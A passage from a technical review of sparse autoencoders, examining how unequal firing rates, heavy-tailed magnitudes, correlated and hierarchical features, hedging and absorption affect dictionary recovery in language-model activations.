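| 0 | TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | ReLU | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | TopK | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | ReLU | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
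| 0.7 | TopK | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1 | ReLU | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1 | TopK | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

For comparison, random directions would have best matches with a cosine of about 0.14 at the largest size. Both kinds of SAE recover nearly everything in the easiest setting but miss most of it in the hardest ones. Choi and colleagues say recovery declines as the dictionary grows and as firing rates become more unequal, but TopK SAEs with 9,216 or 12,288 atoms did worse with equal rates than with any of the unequal ones. This may be because frequent atoms stand out and are easy to learn early, an advantage no atom has when rates are equal.

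Choi and colleagues also trained a dictionary without an encoder, using a method called ConSDL. For each activation, ConSDL solves the non-negative lasso with the current dictionary, re-estimates the selected coefficients without the penalty, and only then updates the atoms. It also penalises pairs of very similar atoms that are active together. They report near-perfect recovery of both the dictionary and the codes in all 16 settings. So despite the earlier failures, the activations contain enough information to learn the dictionary when features fire at unequal rates, at least up to an exponent of 1 and with independent firing.

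Part of the SAEs' failure comes from the encoder. When Choi and colleagues kept a trained ReLU dictionary and solved for each code separately, the average correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.83 to 0.98 in the easiest setting. For the TopK SAE with 12,288 equally frequent atoms, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because most of the dictionary was wrong. At an exponent of 1, ReLU SAEs of all four dictionary sizes reconstructed activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation would have. This was a failure of training, since the SAEs could have produced that constant guess through the decoder's bias.

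Solving for each code separately is not enough on its own. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also removed the encoder during training, and their method recovered much less as the dictionary grew. Choi and colleagues could not get stable results when they tried to reproduce it, so the extra steps in ConSDL may be important.

Rare atoms may also be easier to recover in the synthetic test than in a language model. With an exponent of 1 and 12,288 atoms, the six most frequent atoms fire on every activation and the rarest still fires about 490 times in a million, but a language model may have far rarer features. On GPT-2 Small, ConSDL dictionaries from different seeds matched with an average cosine of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for TopK SAEs. This greater consistency accompanied correct recovery in the synthetic data, but it does not guarantee correct recovery.

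### Are magnitudes heavy-tailed?

Features can also differ in how strongly they fire. Many dictionary learning theorems assume that each feature's non-zero coefficients follow a sub-Gaussian distribution, in which large values are at most about as common as under a Gaussian. This rules out heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large values are more common than under any exponential distribution.

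The skewed statistics that researchers report mostly describe differences between latents. Peter and Søgaard found that a latent's mean squared activation falls as a power of its rank, with exponents from 1.03 to 1.27. But they averaged over all tokens, including those on which the latent is zero, so this quantity is the firing rate multiplied by the mean squared activation when the latent is active. The exponents for the firing rate alone were almost the same, so differences in firing rate could produce nearly all of this pattern.

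Zhang and Wang found that, in the median SAE, 3.3% of latents carry half of the total activation. Differences in firing rate alone could produce a similar concentration. If every active latent fired with the same strength and the rates followed Ayonrinde's fit, half of the total would come from 4% of the latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents, 2% with 16,384 and 1% with 65,536.

An SAE also distorts feature magnitudes. The lasso with penalty λ estimates an isolated coefficient z as z − λ, and an L1 penalty similarly shrinks the activations of a ReLU SAE. With λ = 0.2, true coefficients of 1 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.1, so the ratio between them grows from 3.3 to 8. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it discards weak firings, as He and colleagues note, so its non-zero values lack the lower end of the distribution.

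These measurements do not establish whether the coefficients of individual features are heavy-tailed or sub-Gaussian. Choi and colleagues assumed a log-normal distribution for theirs. It is heavy-tailed by the formal definition, but with the small spread they chose (σ = 0.25), 95% of the values lie between 0.61 and 1.63. Their near-perfect recovery is therefore little evidence of how well recovery works for features whose strength varies by a factor of ten or more.

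### A strong feature can hide a weak one

Whether such variation matters depends on the algorithm. Suppose that a strong and a weak feature are active, with

x = 10a₁ + a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. An inactive atom a₃ has a cosine of 0.15 with a₁ and 0 with a₂. The inner products of x with the three atoms are 10, 1 and 1.5.

Thresholding, which keeps the atoms with the largest inner products, selects a₁ and a₃ and misses the weak feature. In the running example's random dictionary, about 11 atoms have a cosine above 0.1 with any given atom, so when one feature is ten times as strong as another, about 11 inactive atoms can have larger inner products than the weaker feature's atom.

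Basis pursuit finds the right code. The best approximation of a₃ by the active atoms has coefficients w = (0.15, 0), so Fuchs's condition holds easily, and it would still hold if the strong coefficient were 10,000. Orthogonal matching pursuit also succeeds, because it subtracts a₁'s contribution before it selects the next atom.

Ruetz and Schnass's theorem for thresholding includes this effect. Let R be the largest active coefficient divided by the smallest. For a failure probability of at most ε, the theorem requires

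B² ≤ 1/(8e²R² ln(4K/ε)) and μ² ≤ 1/(8R² ln(4K/ε)).

With equal rates and evenly spread atoms, B² is about S/d, so the number of active atoms the theorem permits falls as 1/R². If the strongest feature is ten times as strong as the weakest, that number is a hundredth of what it would be if all features were equally strong.

An SAE's encoder works much like thresholding, although training can remove some of the interference. If the encoder weights for a₃ are a₃ − 0.15a₁, a₃'s score in the example drops from 1.5 to 0. But with more atoms than dimensions, no encoder can cancel the overlaps between all pairs of atoms, and the remaining interference grows with the strength of the active features.

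### Magnitudes with noise and an unknown dictionary

When there is noise, magnitudes matter even for ℓ1 methods. In the three-atom example, the lasso estimates the weak coefficient as 1 − λ, so it keeps a₂ only if λ is below 1. To keep noise from activating any of K = 4,096 atoms, λ must be about σ√(2 ln K), or 4.1σ. Both requirements can be met only if σ is below about 0.25, regardless of the strong feature. Candès and Plan's minimum coefficient of 8σ√(2 ln K) comes from the same two requirements, with a larger constant. In a language model, the noise includes whatever the sparse sum leaves out, so weak features may be unrecoverable even if the atoms are known exactly.

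Very large coefficients are also a problem when the dictionary is unknown. The learning algorithms estimate atoms by averaging over many activations, and a few extreme values can dominate an average. The theorem of Arora and colleagues therefore requires the coefficients to have light tails as well as a minimum magnitude.

For log-normal coefficients with spread σ, the variance of the squared coefficient, divided by its squared mean, is

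e^(4σ²) − 1.

Estimating an atom's mean squared coefficient with a standard error of 10% takes about 28 firings at σ = 0.25, the value Choi and colleagues used. It takes about 5,400 firings at σ = 1, where 95% of values lie between 0.14 and 7.1. The rarest atom in the running example fires on 1 token in 1,300, so the estimate would take about 37,000 tokens at σ = 0.25 and 7 million at σ = 1.

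## Do features fire independently of one another?

The sampling models that allow unequal firing rates still assume that atoms fire independently, but features that share a topic tend to fire together. A page about football activates many football features, and most other pages activate none of them.

### Latents that fire together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for groups of this kind in an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The SAE had about 16,000 latents, with an average of 41 active per token. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They clustered the latents by phi coefficient. With two clusters, latents for code and mathematics separated from latents for English prose. With three, the English latents split into one group for short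 messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* found more specialised clusters in GPT-2 Small, including one whose latents together track the position within a web address. Most latents in these clusters still made sense individually. The clusters were smaller and rarer in wider SAEs, so some of the co-firing may come from SAEs having too few latents.

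Some co-occurrence reflects where the text came from. Jiang and colleagues found that in the Pile, latents for questions and answers occur with latents for software, because Stack Exchange is a major source. Latents for biography occur with latents for category labels, because biographies on Wikipedia come with category labels.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used a narrower window, counting how often one latent fires within 16 tokens of another and dividing by the count expected by chance. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, they show groups of latents for sports, clinical studies and family. Members of the same group fire near each other far more often than chance, while members of different groups rarely do. They picked these three groups as illustrations, so the result does not show how typical the pattern is.

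Luo and colleagues ran a second, more systematic test on Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they identified eight "partners", the other latents that most often fire near it. They then joined exam questions into sequences in which a new document either continued the subject or changed it. Partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. Randomly chosen latents with similar firing rates showed no such difference.

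All of these counts span more than one token, but a shared topic is also enough to make two features fire on the same token more often than independence predicts. Suppose two features fire only in the 5% of text that is about sport. Within that text, each fires on 2% of tokens, independently of the other. Over all text, each fires on 1 token in 1,000, so independence predicts that they fire together on one token per million, but they actually do so on 20 per million.

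### Dependence between neighbouring tokens

Topics also make neighbouring tokens resemble each other, which violates the assumption that samples are independent draws. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how well a weighted sum of earlier activations from the same text can reproduce an activation. In two language models, 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of this would occur even if the tokens were unrelated, since 500 unrelated vectors would explain about 500/d of the variance in a d-dimensional activation, or 12% at d = 4,096.

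The distribution also changes with position in the text. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions activations vary over at each position and found that the number rises steadily. They interpret this to mean that more concepts are present as context accumulates. If so, S grows too, and a guarantee that holds only up to a fixed number of active atoms might apply early in a document but fail later.

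Latents differ in how long their activity persists. Luo and colleagues measured how strongly activations still point along a latent's direction after it fires. This signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control that joined sentences from different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document's subject. They also trained SAEs in which each latent keeps a fraction λ of its previous value at every token. The median λ was 0.125 for Pythia-160M and 0.338 for Pythia-12B. At these values, little of a latent's original value remains after three tokens. The most persistent 5% of latents in the larger model had a λ above 0.622, which leaves at least 9% after five tokens. A latent can also persist by firing again, which λ does not measure.

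Dependence between tokens is harmless when the dictionary is known, because each activation is a separate recovery problem, but it makes the data less informative when the dictionary is unknown. Suppose a feature fires on 1 token in 1,000, in unbroken runs that average 50 tokens. A million tokens then contain about 1,000 firings but only about 20 runs. If the run lengths follow a geometric distribution, the estimated firing rate has a standard error of about 32%, compared with 3% for independent firings. Reducing the error to 3% takes about 100 times as many tokens.

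A researcher could largely restore independent sampling by taking one random token from each document. This would discard most of the data, but text is plentiful. Features within a token would still be dependent. For example, the features for Vienna and Austria would still fire together.

### When co-firing is harmful

With a known dictionary, co-firing need not hurt recovery. If the atoms for Vienna and Austria are perpendicular, they can always fire together without being hard to tell apart. What matters is whether the pairs that fire together also overlap. One measure is the sum of squared cosines between the different atoms in a support I. Its average over all supports is

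E Σ_{i≠j in I} (a_i · a_j)² = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij (a_i · a_j)²,

where p_ij is the rate at which atoms i and j fire together. The smaller this sum, the closer D_Iᵀ D_I is to the identity matrix, and the better conditioned the support is.

The running example, with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 20 active at a time, shows how the two factors combine. Divide the atoms into 256 topics of 16 atoms each. The atoms of a topic either point in unrelated random directions or have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. Supports are either uniformly random or take ten atoms from one topic and the other ten from ten different topics. The average sum of squared cosines is then:

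| Supports | Unrelated directions within a topic | Cosine of 0.3 within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Ten atoms from one topic | 0.49 | 8.5 |

Co-firing alone changes nothing, and similar directions alone change little, because a random support rarely contains two atoms from one topic. Together, co-firing and similar directions raise the sum about 17-fold. D_Iᵀ D_I then stretches the direction that the ten atoms share by a factor of 3.7, whereas the typical-case proofs need every factor to be between 0.5 and 1.5. Badly conditioned supports are now normal, but those proofs rely on them being rare.

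In the active topic, the ten active atoms approximate each of the six inactive atoms with coefficients of 0.081. If all ten active atoms have positive signs, the quantity in Fuchs's condition is 0.81, compared with a typical value of 0.26 under random signs. Basis pursuit works as long as this quantity stays below 1, but chance overlaps with the other ten active atoms are typically about 0.1 and will sometimes push it above 1.

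Noise causes another problem when atoms point in similar directions. Suppose the atoms for Christmas and December have a cosine of 0.9 and both are active. Even with the support known, the error in estimating the difference between their coefficients would be 3.2 times what it would be for perpendicular atoms, while the error in estimating their sum would be smaller. The activation therefore shows clearly that the Christmas-and-December theme is present, but not how much each feature contributes.

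Co-firing makes the number of active features vary more from token to token, whatever the features' directions. If features fire in groups, some tokens have far more active features than average, and that number may exceed the limit under which a theorem guarantees recovery.

Learning an unknown dictionary is more sensitive to co-occurrence. The averaging step in the dictionary learning proof showed that the features that fire alongside a positive feature contaminate the estimate of its atom, even if all atoms are perpendicular. The recovery theorem of Chen and colleagues therefore sets an explicit limit on co-occurrence.

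A recent result by Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, shows how the random assumptions can remove co-firing from a calculation. They bound the unintended effects of changing one feature inside a language model. Part of the bound is the expected size of the interference (DᵀD − Id)z. For uniformly random supports and mean-zero coefficients, they reduce it to the average squared cosine over all pairs of atoms, so every pair counts equally. With positive coefficients, the squared interference on atom a_j also contains the terms

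(a_j · a_i)(a_j · a_l) E[z_i z_l],

one for each pair of other atoms i and l. Within a topic whose atoms share a direction, all of these factors are positive and the terms add up. A low average cosine over the whole dictionary could hide strong interference within such topics.

### Do features that fire together point in similar directions?

Li and colleagues clustered the latents again, using only the cosines between their decoder directions, and compared the result with the co-occurrence clusters. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement after shuffling the cluster labels. A classifier that predicted a latent's co-occurrence cluster from its direction was 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions. These figures rule out chance but don't measure the strength of the link, since with 16,000 latents even a weak link can be many standard deviations from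 zero. Li and colleagues also found that latents with higher cosine similarity have higher phi coefficients, though this trend is less pronounced in the model's first layer than in layer 12.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that co-firing is only partly linked to similarity in direction. They tried to improve an SAE's reconstruction of a token by using the latents that had fired on earlier tokens. Each of those latents could add back its own direction and the directions of eight others. Choosing the eight latents nearest in direction helped more than choosing its eight co-firing partners. The partners were only slightly better than random latents whose directions overlapped as much but which did not co-fire. If a latent's partners were usually its nearest neighbours, the two choices would have performed about equally well.

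SAE training could also create some of the overlap. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a 65,536-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B with and without a penalty on overlapping decoder directions. The overlap was greatest without the penalty, and reducing it did not lower the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. But they had also fine-tuned the language model around each SAE, so the experiment shows that a model can work with more nearly perpendicular features without showing that the original model's features were already like that.

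### How training can align features that fire together

In an experiment with known features, one can check whether a network itself places co-firing features close together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, built one called bag-of-words superposition. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, apart from very common words such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records which words appear, so the true code z consists of zeros and ones. The co-occurrences are those of real text. A small network compresses z into d dimensions and tries to rebuild it. Its output for word i is

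ẑ_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) z_j + b_i),

where w_i is the vector that represents the word and b_i is a bias. The sum is the interference from other words.

If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise, and the network would do best to keep the vectors far apart and use a negative bias to suppress the remaining interference. When words are correlated, interference can help. For example, if two words always occur together, the network can give them the same vector with a squared length of 1/2. When both are present, each contributes 1/2 to its own output and 1/2 to the other's, so both outputs are exactly 1. This uses one dimension instead of two and halves the total squared weight. The outputs are wrong only if one word occurs alone, because the network then outputs 1/2 for both.

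The shared arrangement also needs less total squared length for the full vocabulary. Keeping words apart takes a squared length of about 1 per word, or 10,000 in total, while projecting the data onto its d main directions of variation takes a total of only d. Weight decay penalises large squared weights, so training with it favours the shared arrangement. Having few dimensions also favours it.

Prieto and colleagues found both effects. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they occur together. Christmas lay in December's direction, so "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". A text that mentions every month does not produce a false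 "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancel.

For example, the network explained more than half of the variance in whether the word "Beatles" was present in ordinary text, but almost none when given the unusual input of that word alone. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. In dictionary learning, samples where a feature appears alone best reveal its atom, but here the network represents those samples worst.

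Some words relied less on their neighbours. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to suppress interference. With more dimensions, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, although those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. How closely a language model aligns features that fire together may therefore depend on how many spare dimensions it has and how common the features are.

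The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the harmful combination, but not how much of it a language model contains, because the network only has to list the words it received, while a language model has to predict the next token. Ordered patterns can also arise without differences in co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of American cities. Its city representations formed a map because the task required the coordinates, even though every pair of cities appeared equally often.

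### Feature hedging

A narrow SAE can mix features that the language model represents separately. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this using an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each with a coefficient of 1 when active. Ideally, the latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

Suppose the latent fires exactly when f₁ does. To minimise the squared error, the decoder's constant term should be the average activation when the latent is off, and the latent's direction should be the difference between the averages when it is on and off. These are

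constant term = P(f₂ | f₁ off) · f₂

direction = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁ on) − P(f₂ | f₁ off)] · f₂.

If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent's direction is correct. If they are correlated, the latent's direction also includes a multiple of f₂, which is positive when the correlation is positive and negative when it is negative.

Chanin and colleagues observed all three patterns. In one test, f₁ fired on a quarter of samples, and f₂ fired on 20% of those and never without f₁. The formula gives a direction of f₁ + 0.2f₂. Including f₂ reduces the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.040, because it adds a little error when f₁ fires alone but removes more when both fire. In their trained SAE, the f₂ component was about a quarter the size of the f₁ component. This is slightly more than the predicted 0.2 because the encoder also includes a component of f₂, which makes the latent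 respond more strongly when both features are present.

A stronger L1 penalty does not always prevent this mixing. It helped when f₂ also fired without f₁, because a latent that contains f₂ then fires more often and incurs a larger penalty. It did not help when f₂ fired only with f₁ or when the two tended not to fire together, because mixing then causes no extra firings. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features correctly when they were merely correlated. Strict parent-child dependence, where f₂ fires only with f₁, causes a different error in wider SAEs, called absorption.

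Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2b with between 128 and 65,536 latents. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained on another 250 million. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, they should lose those parts. The researchers therefore measured how much more the old decoder directions changed along the new ones than along random directions. They compared the result with that of an SAE that received the same extra training but no new latents. The change was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but even the widest SAEs showed some.

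Hedging complicates the evidence from Li and colleagues. Suppose two latents each represent a different feature, but both also contain 0.2 of each of the same ten other features, which have no latents of their own. If all twelve features are perpendicular, the cosine between the two latents is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Latents from the same topic are likely to share features in this way, so they could point in similar directions even if the model's own features did not.

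### A benchmark with correlated features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on a much larger synthetic dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, an average of 34 active at a time, unequal firing rates and no negative coefficients. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only with its more general parent. A separate mechanism adds correlations by drawing correlated Gaussian values, one per feature, and activating each feature whose value exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate.

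The main score is F1, with each latent treated as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. F1 combines how often the feature is present when the latent fires with how often the latent fires when the feature is present. A perfect detector scores 1. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, scored highest among the SAEs, at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain enough information to detect those features almost perfectly.

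The gap does not measure the effect of correlation alone, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect SAEs for language models to be narrower than the true dictionary too. Even when it works perfectly, training favors hedging in an SAE this narrow, so the result does not show how well an SAE with enough latents would do.

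A more powerful encoder did not fix the problem. One type of SAE in the benchmark, which picks its latents one at a time by matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but poor F1. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more interference between features, its reconstruction improved further but its latents matched the true features less well. The theorem on orthogonal matching pursuit with random supports assumes a known dictionary, but here the algorithm could also learn atoms that exploit chance overlaps.

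Greater variation in coefficient size lowered F1 for every type of SAE, because weak firings are hard to distinguish from interference. But it also made the latents' directions more accurate, perhaps because strong firings make a direction stand out. The average coefficients were between 4 and 5, and at the largest standard deviation tested, 10, the generator sets about a third of the coefficients to zero. If these still count as firings, no detector could find them, and part of the drop in F1 is not due to the SAEs.

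Strengthening the correlations lowered F1 only slightly and had mixed effects on the directions. Most SAEs reconstructed the activations better, as expected from hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that interference and hierarchy masked the effect of correlation.

The correlations were also weak. At the benchmark's standard setting, its formula gives the Gaussian values of two features a typical correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. The formula rescales stronger settings, so the typical correlation stays at or below about 0.08. If two features each fire on 1 token in 1,000, a positive correlation of 0.05 makes them fire together about 1.7 times as often as they would if they were independent, and 0.08 makes them do so about 2.3 times as often. In the sports example, the factor was 20, even though the features had no direct link.

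The benchmark gives features random directions and then pushes them slightly further apart, so features that fire together are no closer in direction than others. The small drop in F1 is therefore evidence about mild co-firing in a dictionary where co-firing does the least harm. Prieto and colleagues propose benchmarking SAEs on bag-of-words superposition, which would test them on known features whose directions reflect their co-occurrence.

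## What do hierarchical and absorbed features do to the guarantees?

Two features form a hierarchy if one, the child, fires only when the other, the parent, also fires. For example, every labrador is a dog, so a feature for labradors should never fire without the feature for dogs. This is the strongest violation of independence other than two features that always fire together.

Hierarchical features, like other features that fire together, do little harm to the guarantees if the dictionary is known and its atoms are perpendicular. They cause problems when an SAE has to learn the dictionary.

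### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let a₁ be the atom for dogs and a₂ the atom for whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs. Suppose that the two are perpendicular and that each has coefficient 1 when active. An SAE with two latents could learn a₁ and a₂, or it could learn a₁ and the merged atom m = (a₁ + a₂)/√2. Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly:

| Token | Code with a₁ and a₂ | ℓ1 norm | Code with a₁ and m | ℓ1 norm |
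|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog | a₁ | 1 | a₁ | 1 |
| A labrador | a₁ + a₂ | 2 | √2 m | 1.41 |

Using the merged atom gives a lower ℓ1 norm and activates only one latent on a labrador token, which frees a latent in a TopK SAE. Training therefore favours the wrong dictionary even though the true features are sparse, linear and perpendicular. The dog latent then fires on every dog except labradors, which is called absorption. A ReLU encoder can produce this gap with weights a₁ − a₂, which give the dog latent a score of 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors.

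Training can also get there gradually. If the child's latent points along a₂ + δa₁, rescaled to length one, the ℓ1 norm on a labrador token is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder's columns, in which case the norm falls from 2 to 1.

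They confirmed the effect with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature (the child, active on 5% of samples) fire only when another (the parent, active on 25%) also fired. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still recovered the two unrelated features. With unit-length atoms, absorption lowers the average ℓ1 norm for this pair from 0.30 to 0.27.

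Absorption in this example depends on the signs of the coefficients as well as on the hierarchy, and random signs would remove the incentive for it. If each coefficient is 1 or −1 with equal chance, half of the labrador tokens contain a₁ − a₂ or its negative. The absorbed dictionary can represent a₁ − a₂ only as 2a₁ − √2 m, which has an ℓ1 norm of 3.41. The average over all labrador tokens is 2.41, compared with 2 for the true dictionary.

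### What the data still determine

The problem remains if we measure sparsity by counting active atoms instead of adding up coefficients. The uniqueness proof by Spielman and colleagues requires that mixing two atoms' rows in the code matrix Z gives a denser row. In a hierarchy, the child's row is non-zero only where the parent's row is too, so adding any multiple of the child's row to the parent's row makes the parent's row no denser. The parent's direction can still be identified from tokens where the parent fires alone, but sparsity determines the child's direction only up to an added multiple of the parent's. More data of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity.

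Requiring non-negative codes limits how much the child can absorb. The parent's latent cannot go below zero, so if reconstruction is exact, the child's latent can take over no more than the parent's lowest strength on any labrador token. Chanin and colleagues saw this when they varied the parent's strength. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, so the child's latent had taken over about 0.78 of the parent. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not fire.

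Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is not strict. When the child fired without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still dropped from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present. This introduced some reconstruction error, because on samples with only the child, the SAE's reconstruction wrongly included about 0.3 of the parent.

Merging can also go the other way. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for the case in which one latent for the whole family replaces the latents for its members, such as a fruit latent that replaces apple, banana and pear. Suppose that k children are active and that each differs from the shared direction by a residual of length α. One latent instead of k saves k − 1 active latents but loses k residuals, each adding α² to the squared error. If every active latent costs λ, the shared latent is cheaper once λ exceeds

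α²k/(k − 1),

which is the threshold that *HiPACE* derives. A strong sparsity penalty can therefore erase the children, whereas the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe leaves gaps in the parent.

### An earlier result on composed features

Toy experiments earlier in 2024 had produced a related distortion, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls feature composition. Every sample contained one of two colours and one of two shapes, and the SAEs mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four original features. The arithmetic is the same as for labradors, since a single latent for "red triangle" adds √2 to the sparsity penalty, while separate latents for "red" and "triangle" add 2.

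In the first version of the data, the colour and the shape always had equal strength. Critics objected that combinations of the two therefore described the samples at least as naturally as the original features did. But the SAEs also learned combinations when the strengths varied independently, and they did not reliably find the original features even when three quarters of the samples contained only a colour or only a shape.

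The experiment was unusually favourable to composition because two colours and two shapes give four features and only four combinations. With ten of each, an SAE would need 100 latents to represent every combination but only 20 to represent the features separately. Absorption needs no extra latents, so limiting the dictionary size does less to prevent it.

### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent feature whose presence they could check, so they used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for a word's first letter, recorded the activation at the word, and trained a linear classifier for each letter. They compared each classifier with the SAE latent whose encoder weights were most similar to it. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, these latents never matched the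 classifiers' accuracy. In SAEs with few active latents per token, when one of these latents fired, the word usually began with its letter, but the latent missed many other words that did.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent did.

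An intervention showed that the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less confident that the word starts with S. When the researchers first removed the part of the latent that pointed in the classifier's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using "starts with S" information at "short", even though the latent for that information was inactive.

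Their absorption rate measures how common this is. The denominator is the number of words whose first letter the linear classifier correctly identifies. A word counts as absorbed if

- every main latent for the letter is silent,
- the latent whose removal hurts the model's answer most has a cosine above 0.025 with the classifier, and
- its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0, measured by how far the correct letter's score exceeds the average score of the other letters.

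Several main latents can split a letter between them, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l. This splitting does not count as absorption, because the latents together still cover the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones. Bussmann and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 in a Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, of which an average of 40 were active per token. A BatchTopK SAE fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token.

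These rates are probably underestimates for first letters, because the measure misses words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the parent's direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has moved the spelling information to another token by then. It is less clear how far the rates apply to other hierarchies. Spelling is unusual in that nearly every word has a parent feature and many words have their own latents that can absorb it.

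### Dorrell's condition

The absorption arithmetic compares two specific dictionaries, while Dorrell asks which sets of latents can be a local optimum when the codes are non-negative. The condition, mentioned earlier for correlated features, concerns what the other latents do while a given latent d is off.

Divide each latent's strength by its average over all tokens, including those on which it is zero. Call the result u_j for latent j, and let θ_dj be the angle between the decoder directions of d and j. For every latent d, the vector with entries

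1 − cos θ_dj

must lie in the convex hull of the vectors u observed while d is off. The convex hull contains every weighted average of these vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

If latents d and j are sometimes both off, the condition is that j must reach at least 1 − cos θ_dj times its average strength on at least one token where d is off. If the two are perpendicular, j must reach at least its average strength on such a token.

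The condition is needed because a latent's activity cannot be negative. Suppose we try to lower the loss by subtracting a little of the labrador latent's activity from the dog latent's and adjusting the decoder to compensate. If the labrador latent ever fires without the dog latent, the subtraction would push the dog latent below zero on that token. Raising the dog latent's baseline would prevent this, but would incur a larger L1 penalty. In a strict hierarchy, the dog latent is always on when the labrador latent is, so we can take this first step towards absorption without making the dog latent negative.

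Suppose that dogs appear on 1% of tokens and labradors on 0.2%, always at the same strength. Several arrangements of latents are possible:

- If the two latents fired independently, the labrador latent would sometimes fire while the dog latent was off, at 500 times its average. The condition requires only 1 for perpendicular directions.
- Mutually exclusive latents, such as ones for labradors and poodles, also pass. While one is off, the other still fires at full strength on some tokens. For a whole set of perpendicular categories, it is enough that all of them are sometimes off together.
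- In a hierarchy, the labrador latent is always zero when the dog latent is off. The convex hull is then a single point, and the condition holds only if 1 − cos θ is zero, which means that the two latents point in exactly the same direction.
- After absorption, the two latents never fire together. Their cosine is 0.71, so the condition requires 0.29, and the labrador latent again reaches 500 times its average while the dog latent is off.

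Absorption therefore turns a hierarchy, which cannot be a local optimum, into a set of exclusive categories that can be one. Splitting also produces exclusive categories, by replacing the dog latent with one latent per breed.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which the SAE was trained. The 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none of these pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs and still no violations. A partial search of larger sets, which compared up to 100 latents with one other, also found none.

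The features of GPT-2 small may still form hierarchies, because the test would have given the same result if the SAE had absorbed every hierarchy. The partly absorbed latents in the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues also pass the pairwise condition.

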